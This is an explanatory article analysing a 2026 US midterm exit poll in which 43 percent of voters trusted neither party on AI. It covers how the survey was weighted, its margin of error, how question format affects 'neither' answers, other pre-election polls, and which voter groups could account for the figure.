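# The 2026 midterm exit poll in which 43 percent of voters trusted neither party on AI

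## The finding and the poll behind it

In the exit poll that CNN published for the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, 43 percent of voters said they trusted neither Democrats nor Republicans to handle artificial intelligence (AI). An exit poll is a survey of people who voted. News organisations commission exit polls because ballots are secret, so official counts show how many votes each candidate received but not who cast them or why. For example, *Shifting demographics helped Democrats win big* (Quarshie, 2026) used exit polls to trace part of the year's result to voters of color who moved back toward the Democrats.

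Midterm elections, held halfway through a president's four-year term, fill every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. In 2026 Democrats took both chambers from the Republicans, which gave President Donald Trump an opposition Congress for his last two years in office. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, cited an Associated Press (AP) count showing that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts had changed hands. By the next morning, ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) showed the Democrats with 54 Senate seats, three more than they needed for control.

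Democrats won on that scale even though AP's own voter survey, carried in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), found that their party was not much more popular than the Republican Party. The survey gave Democrats at least a slight advantage on several major issues, including the economy and government corruption. About 4 in 10 voters said they meant their vote for Congress to express opposition to Trump.

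The AI result fits this pattern. In ABC's table, Democratic and Republican candidates together took about 98 percent of the House vote among men and among women. Even if every voter who backed someone else trusted neither party on AI, those voters would account for only about 2 of the 43 points. So at least 41 percent of voters, roughly, chose a House candidate from a party they did not trust on AI.

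A party-trust question asks which party people trust more to handle an issue. The 43 percent figure covers only the voters who chose neither party on AI. It does not show the question's exact wording, whether voters could also pick something like "both equally", or how the other 57 percent divided. Hypothetically, they could have split 35 percent to 22, giving one party a 13-point lead on AI, or 29 to 28, a virtual tie.

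It seems safe to infer that "neither" was the most common answer. To beat it, a party would have needed at least 44 percent, leaving the other party with at most 13 percent. ABC News put Democrats at 34 percent of voters and Republicans at 33 percent, with independents making up the rest. If a party had only 13 percent, most of its own supporters did not trust it on AI. That is possible, but it would be strange in so partisan an electorate.

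In a CNN poll taken before the midterms, more than 30 percent of Americans trusted neither party on each issue tested, so part of the 43 percent probably has little to do with AI. KION, a Californian television station, carried the poll and also republished an earlier CNN report, *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump* (2025).

### How SSRS makes the survey

CNN's exit poll results come from the Voter Poll, a survey by the research firm SSRS. *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (Conley and Jin, 2026) describes the 2026 edition as a poll of tens of thousands of voters for several news outlets.

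The name "exit poll" comes from an older, simpler design in which interviewers questioned people as they left the polling place. That design works when nearly everyone votes in person on one day, but many Americans now vote early or by post, and election-day interviewers miss most of them. These voters differ from election-day voters in age and party, so leaving them out would skew the results. To include them, SSRS combines thousands of interviews from before the election with interviews at polling places, according to the CNN method note that KION reprinted in 2025. ABC's short definition simplifies this and covers only the polling-place interviews.

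Interviewers begin contacting registered voters online and by telephone before election day. Some have already voted. Others say they will, but some of them will stay home. Because the survey is supposed to describe voters, the pollster has to judge who is likely to vote.

On election day, pollsters move the survey to a sample of polling places chosen to represent different regions and voting histories. At each one, an interviewer approaches voters at a fixed interval, such as every fifth person, and hands them a questionnaire. The interval is fixed because interviewers who could choose freely would tend to pick people who look friendly.

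SSRS then has to combine the two sets of interviews. The groups they cover overlap, because someone who planned in October to vote in person could be interviewed either then or when leaving the polling place. Simply adding the two files together could therefore count election-day voters too heavily. To correct for this, SSRS gives each respondent a weight, a number that sets how much that person's answers count in the total. It chooses the weights so that the combined sample has the right proportions of early and election-day voters, age groups, regions and so on.

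The last adjustment comes after the polls close. Once officials have counted the votes, the pollster knows almost exactly how the electorate voted and can change the weights until the survey matches the count. In a made-up race, 52 percent of respondents voted for party A and 48 percent for party B, but the count gives A 55 percent and B 45. Each A voter then gets a weight of 55/52, or about 1.06, and each B voter a weight of 45/48, or about 0.94. The new weights also shift every other result in the survey a little, including the answers about AI.

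Exit poll figures from election night are therefore provisional. CBS News (2026) warned readers late that evening that its results would keep updating through the night. Two sets of numbers suggest how large the revisions may have been in 2026. ABC's table from the morning of 4 November had men splitting their House vote evenly, 49 to 49, and Latino voters favouring Democrats by 62 to 35. *Exit Poll Difference*, an anonymous spreadsheet labelled CNN, has men at 50 to 48 for the Democrats and Latino voters at 64 to 34. White voters go from 48–51 to 49–49. Most of the differences are a point or two, and nearly all favour the Democrats, as expected if SSRS had reweighted to a count that was slightly better for them. However, the spreadsheet is weak evidence because it is anonymous, and reweighting is a guess at the cause.

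Would a revision of that size have changed the AI result? Probably not by much. With only two parties in the calculation, the change in the overall neither share is

change in neither share = change in party A's vote share × (neither share among A's voters − neither share among B's voters).

If the two parties' voters differed by as much as 20 points in how often they answered "neither", a 1-point rise in the Democratic share would move the overall "neither" figure by 0.2 points, and a 3-point correction would move it by only 0.6. A figure of 43 percent on election night could therefore become 42 or 44 after the final weighting, but a bigger change would need another cause, such as a large correction to the age mix.

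### Why news organisations publish different questions

The 2026 survey appeared under several names. Conley and Jin, writing for NPR, name SSRS but not the outlets that shared its work. CNN's 2025 note directly links CNN to the Voter Poll. AP and ABC also appear to have used the same survey. AP reported about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, and ABC's table covers 79,668 respondents. AP had about 7 in 10 voters under 30 backing Democrats for the House, and ABC had 72 percent; for Hispanic voters, the figures were about 6 in 10 and 62 percent. Two separate surveys could agree this closely, but they would be unlikely to also be about the same size.

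The case is weaker for the other two big broadcasters. Fox News (2026) published its own "Voter Poll" and advertised it as overcoming the limitations of in-person exit polls, which matches the SSRS design in name and purpose. CBS kept the older label, "exit poll".

Outlets that share interviews may publish different results from them. Long questionnaires put people off, especially at a polling place, where they are standing and want to go home, so exit pollsters commonly print more than one version. Every version includes the same core questions and adds some of its own. ABC's respondent counts are consistent with this practice. About 79,500 people answered the questions on age, race, education and party, but only about 39,500, almost exactly half, answered those on union membership, military service, children at home and whether this was their first midterm vote.

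Editors then choose which results to publish. AP led with shifts among young and Hispanic voters. CBS drew attention to data centers, the large computing sites that AI depends on, in the Ohio Senate race. CBS News' follow-up, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), covered the big majorities of voters who opposed having one built in their community. If a question about trust on AI appears only in CNN's results, that isn't evidence that the polls disagree.

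The income percentages in ABC's table leave out people who skipped the question. They add up to 100, even though only 78,247 people gave their income, about 1,400 fewer than answered the question on whether they considered themselves part of Trump's MAGA movement. If CNN calculates the same way, the 43 percent is a share of those who answered the AI question, and it excludes voters who had no view and left it blank.

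### How precise the 43 percent is

Any sample will differ somewhat from the whole electorate by luck of the draw. The usual measure of this is the margin of sampling error at the 95 percent level. If a pollster could repeat the survey many times, an interval of that width around each result would contain the true figure about 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ),

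where p is the share who gave the answer and n is the number of people who answered. With p = 0.43 and a hypothetical n of 10,000, the square root comes to 0.00495 and the margin to 0.0097, or about 1 percentage point either way.

The formula understates the Voter Poll's margin of error because the poll is not a simple random sample. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which is the variance of a result under the survey's actual design divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. A design effect of 2 means that 10,000 interviews carry as much information as 5,000 independent ones. The margin is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, so in this example it rises from 1 point to about 1.4.

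Clustering and unequal weighting both increase an exit poll's design effect. People who vote at the same place tend to live near each other and think alike, so the fiftieth interview there adds less information than the first. A standard approximation of the design effect from clustering is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of interviews at each place and ρ measures how similar neighbours' answers are. With 50 interviews per place and a ρ of only 0.02, clustering alone produces a design effect of 1.98. If half the respondents have a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the weights alone produce a design effect of 1.25. Weighting can have a larger effect on national figures when a pollster interviews extra people in closely fought states, because the pollster must then give those people less weight in the national total.

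Pollsters may have asked the AI question of the full sample, one of the half samples or a smaller group, so the table gives the margin of error on 43 percent for a range of sample sizes. The two larger sizes are the approximate counts in ABC's table. All rows use an assumed design effect of 2.

| People who answered | Simple random sample | Design effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (hypothetical) | ±1.0 points | ±1.4 points |
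| 39,500 | ±0.5 points | ±0.7 points |
| 79,500 | ±0.3 points | ±0.5 points |

Under any of these assumptions, sampling error is too small to turn 43 percent into a third of voters or a majority. At the larger sample sizes, the margin of error is about the same as the rounding error, since a reported 43 could be anything from 42.5 to 43.5. Results for smaller groups are much less certain. Voters under 30 made up 11 percent of the electorate in ABC's table, so a sample of 10,000 would include about 1,100 of them, and a result of 43 percent within that group would have a margin of error of roughly 4 points at the same design effect.

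The calculation covers only sampling error, and in a survey this large other errors are likely to be bigger. Refusals are probably the most serious source. If, for example, 40 percent of the people SSRS approached took part, and 43 percent of them trusted neither party on AI, compared with 38 percent of those who refused, the true share would be 40 percent. The poll would then be off by 3 points, twice the margin of sampling error for a sample of 10,000, and more interviews with the same kinds of people would not reduce that error.

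Weighting only partly corrects this. It can adjust for a sample that has too few young people or too many Democrats, but not for one in which, among Democrats of the same age and education, those who are fed up with politics were less willing to talk to a pollster. That could skew the answers to a question about distrust of both parties, and the direction is not obvious. Disaffected voters may refuse surveys more often, which would make 43 percent too low, or they may welcome the chance to complain, which would make it too high.

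The early interviews add errors because some people who say they will vote never do, and others change their minds before election day. The margin of error also doesn't account for how voters differ from American adults in general. In ABC's table, 35 percent of voters were 65 or over and 47 percent had a college degree, making them older and better educated than adults overall. The 43 percent applies only to people who voted in November 2026, so an accurate poll of all adults could give a different figure.

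The margin of error also does not account for the wording of the question. Listing "neither" as a choice, instead of leaving voters to volunteer it, can change the result by far more than any margin of error in the table.

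## What a "neither" answer measures

Voters can answer "neither" to a party-trust question for at least four reasons. Some distrust both parties on the issue. Some trust both about equally. Some know the issue but have no opinion on which party would handle it better. And some had never thought about it before the pollster asked. To win these voters, a party has to change the minds of those who distrust it, but those who have never connected it with AI may only need to hear from it.

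Distrust is the easiest reason for a "neither" answer to recognise. *Voters favor Democrats on key issues but lack faith in either party* (Beaumont and Sanders, 2026) reported a late-September poll by AP and the research center NORC in which only about 2 in 10 registered voters said that "able to solve important problems" described the Democratic Party very or extremely well. The result for Republicans was similar. The article also quoted Aaron Siever, a battlefield guide from Virginia, who said of the country's big problems that "neither side seems able to fix them". Someone with that view of both parties might answer "neither" on almost any issue, including one they know little about. This general distrust can grow quickly. In September 2025 the Republican polling firm Cygnal (2025) found voters more than twice as likely as in May to trust neither party on the issues.

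People who distrust both parties can still prefer one of them. In Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 51 percent of registered voters wanted Democrats to win the House, but only 22 percent approved of the job Democrats in Congress were doing. Even among Democrats, 43 percent disapproved. Because party-trust questions are comparative, a voter who expects Democrats to handle AI badly and Republicans to handle it worse can truthfully answer "Democrats" or, if the pollster offers it, "neither". Such voters help explain how so many people in CNN's exit poll could vote for a party they did not trust on AI.

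Voters are unusually likely to have no opinion on AI. In a July 2026 survey of voters for the news outlet Puck (2026), 22 percent were unsure whether they approved of Trump's handling of AI. Only 3 percent were unsure on the preceding approval question, and 9 percent were unsure about his handling of the country's 250th anniversary celebrations.

Few people have probably missed the subject altogether, but they can hear a great deal about AI without ever asking themselves which party would handle it better. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, 4 percent had heard nothing about AI and 18 percent only a little. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 83 percent of Americans were hearing news about AI, yet 59 percent had heard little or nothing about Trump's AI summit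 and executive order a few weeks earlier. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, noted that the parties' positions on AI shift so often that voters struggle to tell what each one plans to do.

### What each question format records

A forced-choice question offers only the two parties. Other formats add one or more of "neither", "about the same" and "not sure". The table shows how a voter in each state of mind is likely to respond.

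| What the voter thinks | Forced choice | "Neither" and "unsure" reported as one figure | "Neither" and "about the same" as separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusts both parties | Picks the less bad party, volunteers "no difference" or declines to answer | Neither/unsure | Neither |
| Trusts both equally | Picks a party, volunteers "no difference" or declines | Picks a party or neither/unsure | About the same |
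| Has no opinion | Guesses or declines | Neither/unsure | Either answer, or declines |
| Never thought about it | Guesses or declines | Neither/unsure | Either answer, or declines |

Quinnipiac's poll used a forced-choice question, asking voters which party could do a better job of handling AI. Thirteen percent volunteered that there was no difference, and another 16 percent gave no opinion. Voters who distrust both parties and voters who trust both equally would each answer "no difference", so the 13 percent figure can't separate those two groups, though it does separate them from voters with no opinion.

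On this evidence, AI differs from other issues mainly in how many voters have no opinion. Quinnipiac asked the same question about six other issues, and on average about 8 percent of voters volunteered "no difference" and 5 percent gave no opinion. AI was about 5 points above average on "no difference" and 11 points above on "no opinion". Corruption in government had the opposite pattern, with 16 percent seeing no difference and only 6 percent giving no opinion. Voters seem to have decided that the parties are equally corrupt, or equally clean, while many had not yet formed a view of the parties on AI.

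An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted between 27 February and 3 March (The Washington Times, 2026), used a more detailed format. According to Particle.news' *NBC Poll*, 20 percent said Republicans would handle AI better, 19 percent said Democrats, 33 percent said neither and 24 percent said the parties were about the same. In NBC's own article, *Poll*, Smith (2026) took the results to mean that voters trusted neither party. The 33 percent figure fits that reading, but the 24 percent is harder to interpret because "about the same" could mean equally bad, equally good or equally unknown.

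NBC's four answers add up to 96 percent, which leaves only about 4 percent for people with no opinion. Quinnipiac had four times as many. A likely explanation is that many people without an opinion chose "neither" or "about the same" because one of those answers was available and sounded reasonable, since people probably did not know more about the parties' AI policies in March than in September. So even when a pollster offers "neither" as a separate answer, some of the people who choose it may not distrust either party.

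None of these questions separates people with no opinion from people who had never thought about the matter. To do that, a pollster would have to ask a second question, such as how much the voter had thought about the parties' plans for AI.

How people take the survey also affects which answers they can give. Quinnipiac University's live telephone interviewers can record an answer they did not read out. Someone filling in a questionnaire alone can only choose a printed answer or skip the question. Pollsters have to allow for this difference when they change methods. For example, according to a note in a Washington Post-Ipsos (2026) poll, the questions changed format in January 2024, when an online questionnaire replaced telephone interviews. CNN's exit poll includes voters who filled in a questionnaire at the polling place, so "neither" was very probably one of the printed answers.

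### What happens when a pollster offers "neither"

Survey researchers measure the effect of offering an extra answer with a split-ballot experiment. They randomly split a sample in half, give each half a different version of the question and compare the results. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many of these experiments in the 1970s and collected them in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). When they added a middle answer, such as "about the same", the share who chose it typically rose by 10 to 20 points. When they explicitly offered "no opinion", about a fifth of the sample typically moved to that answer. The people who still took a side usually divided in about the same proportions as they did without the extra answer.

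A forced choice can also produce opinions that people do not hold. In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues published an experiment in which interviewers asked about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. About a third of respondents gave an opinion on it, but far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. Some voters who name a party they trust on AI may likewise be guessing, probably by choosing the one they usually support.

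A poll that prints a "neither" option probably overcounts voters without a preference, while one that forces a choice probably undercounts them. Jon Krosnick and colleagues (2002) found that "no opinion" answers appealed most to people with less education and to people near the end of a long questionnaire. Leaving out the option did not make the other answers less reliable. So some people who choose it could have given a meaningful answer but took the quicker route.

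Two 2026 polls on the cost of living come close to a split-ballot test, though they used separate samples. In the AP-NORC poll of 1,766 registered voters, 38 percent preferred Democrats, 27 percent preferred Republicans, and 35 percent chose neither party. Quinnipiac's forced-choice question, asked at about the same time, had Democrats at 49 percent and Republicans at 36, with 14 percent choosing neither. The share choosing neither differs by 21 points, but the Democratic lead is similar, at 11 points in the AP-NORC poll and 13 in Quinnipiac's. Schuman and Presser's experiments would predict this pattern.

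Offering "neither" sometimes has a smaller effect. Cygnal's *Survey of Likely 2026 General Election Voters* (2026), a June poll of 1,500 people, offered "neither" in its party-trust questions. On the cost of living, 45 percent trusted Democrats and 41 percent Republicans, so 14 percent chose neither party, the same share as in Quinnipiac's forced choice. On cutting wasteful spending, 18 percent said "neither". The effect probably depends on details such as where "neither" appears in the list and whether people hear or read it.

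Quinnipiac and Navigator both asked about AI, the economy and immigration, so the shares who chose neither party can be compared to see whether AI stands out under different question formats. In the table, Quinnipiac's figures combine "no difference" with "no opinion", and Navigator's combine "neither" with "unsure".

| Issue | Quinnipiac | Navigator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 9% | 20% | 11 points |
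| Economy | 10% | 26% | 16 points |
| AI | 29% | 44% | 15 points |

The share answering "neither" is 11 to 16 points higher on every issue in Navigator's format than in Quinnipiac's, so a sizable part of Navigator's 44 percent on AI has nothing to do with AI. But the share is higher for AI than for the economy in both polls, by 19 points in Quinnipiac's and 18 in Navigator's. The format changes how many people answer "neither" without removing the gap between AI and older issues.

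### The autumn polls on AI

Four pollsters published party-trust results on AI in the seven weeks before the election, and they disagreed on which party was ahead. The New York Times and Siena asked which party voters trusted more to handle AI and found Republicans ahead by 42 percent to 40. Rothschild, who reported the result for Axios on 15 September, noted that the lead was within the margin of error. AI was still the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. On AI, they led by 14 points among men and 15 among people aged 45 to 64, but trailed by 6 among women and 32 among people under 30.

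A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a "significant advantage" for Democrats in a telephone and online survey of 1,074 likely voters. Rasmussen's free summary does not include the party shares, so the size of that lead can't be compared with the others. Democrats led by 13 points on Quinnipiac's forced-choice question. Navigator, a progressive polling project, asked whether people trusted Democrats or "Trump and Republicans" on AI. Democrats led by 9 points, with 44 percent unsure or trusting neither.

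The last column of the table gives the Democrats' share of only those respondents who chose a party, which makes it easier to compare polls with different formats.

| Poll | Date | Sample | Democrats | Republicans | Chose neither party | Democrats' share of those who chose a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | Published 15 September | Voters | 40% | 42% | 18% | 49% |
| Rasmussen Reports | 16–17 and 20 September | 1,074 likely voters | Ahead | Behind | Not in free summary | Not in free summary |
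| Quinnipiac University | Published 29 September | Registered voters | 42% | 29% | 29% | 59% |
| Navigator Research | 1–5 October | Americans | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |

The difference between the Democrats' 13-point lead in Quinnipiac's poll and their 9-point lead in Navigator's seems to come entirely from question format. Among people who chose a party, the Democrats' share was almost identical in the two polls, but fewer of Navigator's respondents chose one.

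Pushing voters harder to name a party cannot fully explain why the New York Times/Siena result differs from Quinnipiac's. The New York Times/Siena question may have done so, which would fit the small share of voters left over. But splitting 11 of Quinnipiac's 29 unattached points evenly between the parties would give Democrats 47.5 percent and Republicans 34.5, still a 13-point lead. Even if all 11 points went to Republicans, Democrats would lead by 42 to 40. Matching the New York Times/Siena result would require another 2 points to switch from Democrats to Republicans.

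Such a one-sided move is unlikely, because both parties had supporters who didn't prefer their own party on AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 39 percent wanted a Republican House but only 29 percent preferred Republicans on AI, 10 points fewer. For Democrats the figures were 51 and 42 percent, a 9-point gap. If a question that pressed harder for a choice had led these supporters to name their usual party, both parties would have gained about equally.

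Differences between the samples do not explain the 15-point gap on AI either. If New York Times/Siena had simply interviewed more Republicans, Democrats would have done worse in its poll on other issues too. They led by 7 points on the economy, 8 on the cost of living and 7 on immigration, compared with 6, 13 and 3 in Quinnipiac's poll. The average lead across these issues is 7.3 points in both polls. The balance of men and women could not account for the gap, because even an all-female New York Times/Siena sample would have given Democrats a lead of only 6 points on AI.

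Sampling error could explain part of the 10-point difference between the polls' Democratic shares, 49 and 59 percent, but probably not all of it. If each poll had 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on that difference would be about 5 points for simple random samples and 7 points with a design effect of 2.

The remaining possible explanation is timing, which the earlier polls help to test. Democrats had 49 percent of those who chose a party in both NBC's March poll and New York Times/Siena's September poll. The polls used very different formats, and about 61 percent chose neither party in NBC's, compared with 18 percent in New York Times/Siena's. Fox News also found voters closely divided in April. An earlier survey, Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, had Democrats at 23 percent and Republicans at 25, which gives Democrats 48 percent of those who chose. The parties were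 roughly level in all these polls, whatever the format, but Democrats led in every poll that began after New York Times/Siena published its own.

A real shift toward Democrats in the second half of September would fit this sequence, but it would have to be specific to AI, because the wider contest barely moved. The Marist Poll's *2026 Midterm Elections, September 2026* (2026) had Democrats 12 points ahead for Congress on 14–15 September, and Quinnipiac had them 12 points ahead for the House two weeks later. AI was in the news, and Rothschild wrote that fears about it had "burst into the open" in the days before the New York Times/Siena release. Opinion of the technology itself was also unsettled. Navigator found 42 percent favourable and 51 percent unfavourable in September, then 46 and 45 in early October.

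Rasmussen began interviewing the day after New York Times/Siena published, so part of the shift would have had to happen within days, which makes timing a less convincing explanation. The questions also differ in wording. A voter might think Democrats would do "a better job" on AI without trusting them more, and naming Trump could put off some voters who like other Republicans. But the Democratic share differed by only a point between Navigator, which named Trump, and Quinnipiac, which did not. Timing, perhaps with some sampling luck, is still the best available explanation for which party led, but format much better explains how many people chose neither.

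### How the "neither" group could reverse a lead

When a large share of voters choose neither party, a small lead on AI says little about which party they would prefer if they had to choose. Take a hypothetical poll in which 43 percent say "neither", 30 percent trust party A and 27 percent trust party B. Party A leads by 3 points. Now suppose the pollster asks the "neither" group to pick a party anyway, and they split 55 to 45 in favour of B:

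party A: 30 + 0.45 × 43 = 49.35 percent

party B: 27 + 0.55 × 43 = 50.65 percent

Party A's 3-point lead has become a deficit of 1.3 points, although nobody who named a party the first time has changed their answer.

The general rule is simple. If the leading party is L points ahead and N percent of voters chose neither party, the two parties draw level when the trailing party receives this share of the N percent:

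break-even share = 1/2 + L / (2N).

In the exit poll, one party led by 3 points and 43 percent answered "neither." If everyone in that group had to pick a party, the trailing party would need 53.5 percent of them to erase the lead. In Navigator's poll, Democrats led by 9 points and 44 percent did not choose a party, so Republicans would need about 60 percent of that group. Quinnipiac's Democratic lead would be harder to erase, since Republicans would need about 72 percent of the 29 percent who did not choose a party. On the cost of living, where Quinnipiac had Democrats 13 points ahead and only 14 percent did not choose a party, Republicans would need 96 percent.

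The calculation assumes that everyone in the group eventually picks a party, but whether they do may depend on why they said "neither". People with no opinion may form one once they hear a party's position, while people who distrust both may keep refusing to choose, and each refusal makes a lead harder to overturn. If half of the 43 percent in the hypothetical poll still answered "neither", party B would need 57 percent of the other half to draw level.

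## Which voters trusted neither party

Nationally, 43 percent of voters trusted neither party, but the share could vary widely between groups. Pollsters show such differences in a crosstab, a table that breaks a result down by group, such as age or party. Even without a crosstab, the total limits how many of these voters could have come from any one group. For instance, a group that makes up a tenth of the electorate cannot account for half of them. Other polls from 2026 narrow the possibilities further, though they surveyed different people and often used different questions.

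### Rates and shares

It is easy to confuse how common an answer was within a group with how many of the people who gave it belong to that group. A small group can have a very high rate of "neither" answers and still supply few of them. The two quantities are linked by a formula:

group's share of "neither" voters = group's share of all voters × rate of "neither" within the group / 0.43.

The party shares in the next table are ABC's. The rates are hypothetical, not CNN's, and were chosen only so that the three groups together produce 43 percent.

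| Party | Share of voters | Hypothetical rate of "neither" | Contribution to the 43 points | Share of "neither" voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 34% | 38% | 12.9 | 30% |
| Republicans | 33% | 32% | 10.6 | 25% |
| Independents | 33% | 59% | 19.5 | 45% |

In this example, most of the voters who trusted neither party were Democrats or Republicans, even though a majority of independents trusted neither. A party trying to win over these voters would miss more than half of them if it spoke only to independents.

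Voters aged 65 or over made up 35 percent of the electorate, while voters under 30 made up only 11 percent. If more than about 31 percent of the older group answered "neither", they outnumbered the younger group among "neither" voters, even if every voter under 30 gave that answer.

### What group sizes rule out

The same formula gives the largest and smallest share of "neither" voters that could have come from any group. The largest share assumes that everyone in the group said "neither", up to the full 43 percent of voters. The smallest assumes that everyone outside the group said "neither", up to the same limit, so only the remainder came from the group.

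The sizes of the racial groups below come from *Exit Poll Difference*, the anonymous spreadsheet of CNN figures. The spreadsheet is somewhat easier to trust because its House results for men and for white women match those in Mesa's Newsweek article, *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts* (2026). The other group sizes come from ABC.

| Group | Share of all voters | Smallest possible share of "neither" voters | Largest possible share of "neither" voters |
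|---|---|---|---|
| White voters | 73% | 37% | 100% |
| Democrats and Republicans together | 67% | 23% | 100% |
| Aged 65 or over | 35% | 0% | 81% |
| Independents | 33% | 0% | 77% |
| Under 30 | 11% | 0% | 26% |
| Latino voters | 10% | 0% | 23% |
| Black voters | 9% | 0% | 21% |

Independents alone cannot account for the 43 percent of voters who trusted neither party. Even if every independent gave that answer, another 10 points would have to come from people who call themselves Democrats or Republicans, about 15 percent of that group. By the same reasoning, at least 22 percent of white voters answered "neither".

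The limits are uninformative for sex and education. Men were 47 percent of voters and women 53 percent, and voters with and without a college degree split the same way. Each of these groups is more than 43 percent of voters, so any one of them could in principle have given all the "neither" answers or none.

### Party and House vote

Many independents usually side with one party, which makes them a poor stand-in for people who reject both. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked voters who identified with neither major party which one they agreed with more often. Forty-three percent said Democrats and 24 percent said Republicans. Another 23 percent agreed with both equally often, and 10 percent were unsure.

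If the independents in the exit poll divided in the same way, about a third of them, or 11 percent of all voters, didn't usually side with either party. Even if everyone in that group answered "neither" on AI, they would make up only about a quarter of the 43 percent. The other three quarters would be people who belong to a party or usually agree with one but didn't trust it on AI.

Many voters who trust neither party on AI can still name one when a pollster presses them to choose. When Fox News asked in April which party would handle AI better, 51 percent of registered voters said Democrats and 46 percent said Republicans, leaving 3 percent who named neither. Independents split 54 to 46, which accounts for all of them. Among Republicans, 84 percent chose their own party and 13 percent chose the Democrats. A voter who says "neither" when the option is available may therefore still have a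 preference, perhaps a weak one, and party loyalty doesn't always determine it.

The balance between Democratic and Republican House voters among those who trusted neither party is harder to estimate. The spreadsheet's results for men and women imply a national House vote of about 55 percent Democratic and 44 percent Republican. If both parties' voters answered "neither" at the same rate, Democratic voters would make up about 55 percent of the group. Republican voters would have to answer "neither" 1.25 times as often to match them in number.

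Quinnipiac's September poll offers a rough substitute for the missing rates. The gap between each party's House support and its support on AI means that at least 26 percent of Republican supporters (10 of 39 points) and 18 percent of Democratic ones (9 of 51) did not choose their own party on AI. The Republican rate appears to exceed the Democratic one by more than the 1.25 times needed, but some of those Republicans must have chosen the Democrats. If 13 percent of Republican supporters did, as in the Fox News poll, only half of the Republican minimum is left for voters who chose neither party. The Democratic minimum would also shrink, by an unknown amount. It seems more likely than not that Democratic voters were the larger part of the 43 percent, but only because there were more of them, not because of any evidence that they gave the answer more often.

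Opposition to Trump can explain how so many people voted Democratic without trusting Democrats on AI, since someone voting against him does not need a view of the party's AI policy. Mesa reports that 44 percent of voters meant their House vote to express opposition to Trump. If nearly all of them voted Democratic, they were about 80 percent of the party's House voters. In July, Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center* (2026) had similarly found that 81 percent of Democrats and people who lean Democratic thought of their vote as one against Trump.

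CNN's analysis of the result, *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026), supports this account. It described a broad coalition that opposed Trump but disagreed about which issues matter most. A party can win with such a coalition even if many of its supporters doubt it on a particular subject.

Republican voters were less united in their motives. Among registered voters on the Republican side, Pew found that 44 percent considered their vote a vote for Trump and 50 percent said he was not much of a factor. The second group may feel less bound to Trump's policies, so they might have been more likely to answer "neither" on AI. Checking this would require a crosstab by view of Trump, because a crosstab by party would combine the two groups.

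Ideology might matter more among Democrats. Beaumont and Sanders reported that slightly fewer than half of Democratic voters in the late September AP-NORC poll called their party "too moderate", while most Republican voters thought theirs was about right. Democrats who want their party to go further could well distrust it on AI. But they could also distrust it less on AI than on other issues, or still prefer it to the Republicans by a wide margin, so their discontent is weak evidence of how they would answer this question.

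### Age, sex, race and education

The evidence on young voters is mixed. An AP-NORC poll from early 2026, carried by the Indiana newspaper The Republic, found that Americans under 45 and independents were especially likely to dislike both parties, which should make both groups more likely to answer "neither." But in the New York Times/Siena poll, Democrats led by 32 points on AI among people under 30, so many young voters must have picked a party, although the question may have pushed them to.

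A crosstab from the exit poll could settle the matter if the difference were more than a few points. Mesa gives a margin of error of 0.6 points for about 79,500 respondents, which implies a design effect of about 3. The margin for voters under 30 would be roughly 1.8 points if the whole sample answered the AI question, and about 3.6 points if a quarter of it did.

Voters with less education may have been more likely to say "neither" for a reason unrelated to AI, because it can serve the same purpose as a "no opinion" answer, which appeals most to people with less education. The effect on the makeup of the group would probably be modest. If 47 percent of voters without a degree and 38.5 percent of graduates said "neither", the total would be 43 percent, and voters without a degree would make up 58 percent of the group, compared with 53 percent of the electorate.

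The polls provide more data on how men and women feel about AI than on how often they trust neither party with it. Fox News found that women without a college degree were among the groups most negative about AI, with 60 percent viewing it unfavourably, compared with 64 percent of independents and 61 percent of Democrats. Voters who dislike AI might doubt that anyone can manage it, or they might turn to whichever party promises tougher rules. The opposite leads among men and women in the New York Times/Siena poll don't show how many trusted neither party, because a lead can be the same size whether that share is 10 percent or 50 percent.

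Other polls offer less evidence on race than on any other characteristic. The table of limits shows that Latino and Black voters together could have made up at most 44 percent of the "neither" group, but it does not show how common the answer was among them. Non-white voters backed Democratic House candidates by 72 percent to 26 in the CNN spreadsheet, but that vote is not a reliable measure of their trust on AI, because so many people voted for a party they did not trust on the subject.

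### How unpopular the parties were

Favourability questions, which ask whether people have a good or bad opinion of a party, help show how much of the 43 percent could be voters who would not trust either party on any issue.

Both parties were unpopular at the start of the year. In the AP-NORC poll carried by The Republic, only about a third of adults viewed each party favourably. In a CNN poll from before the midterms, carried by the Missouri television station ABC 17 News, 28 percent viewed the Democratic Party favourably and 32 percent viewed the Republican Party favourably. The Republican Party did better mainly because its supporters liked it more than Democratic supporters liked theirs.

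Opinions of Democrats and Republicans in Congress then improved, and the gap between the parties almost closed. Net favourability is the percentage with a favourable view minus the percentage with an unfavourable one. In the polling firm YouGov's *More independents say Republican Party too extreme than say Democratic Party is* (2026), it rose from −33 in January to −17 in June for Democrats in Congress, and from −24 to −18 for Republicans in Congress. Much of the Democratic recovery came from the party's own supporters, among whom net favourability rose from +30 to +66.

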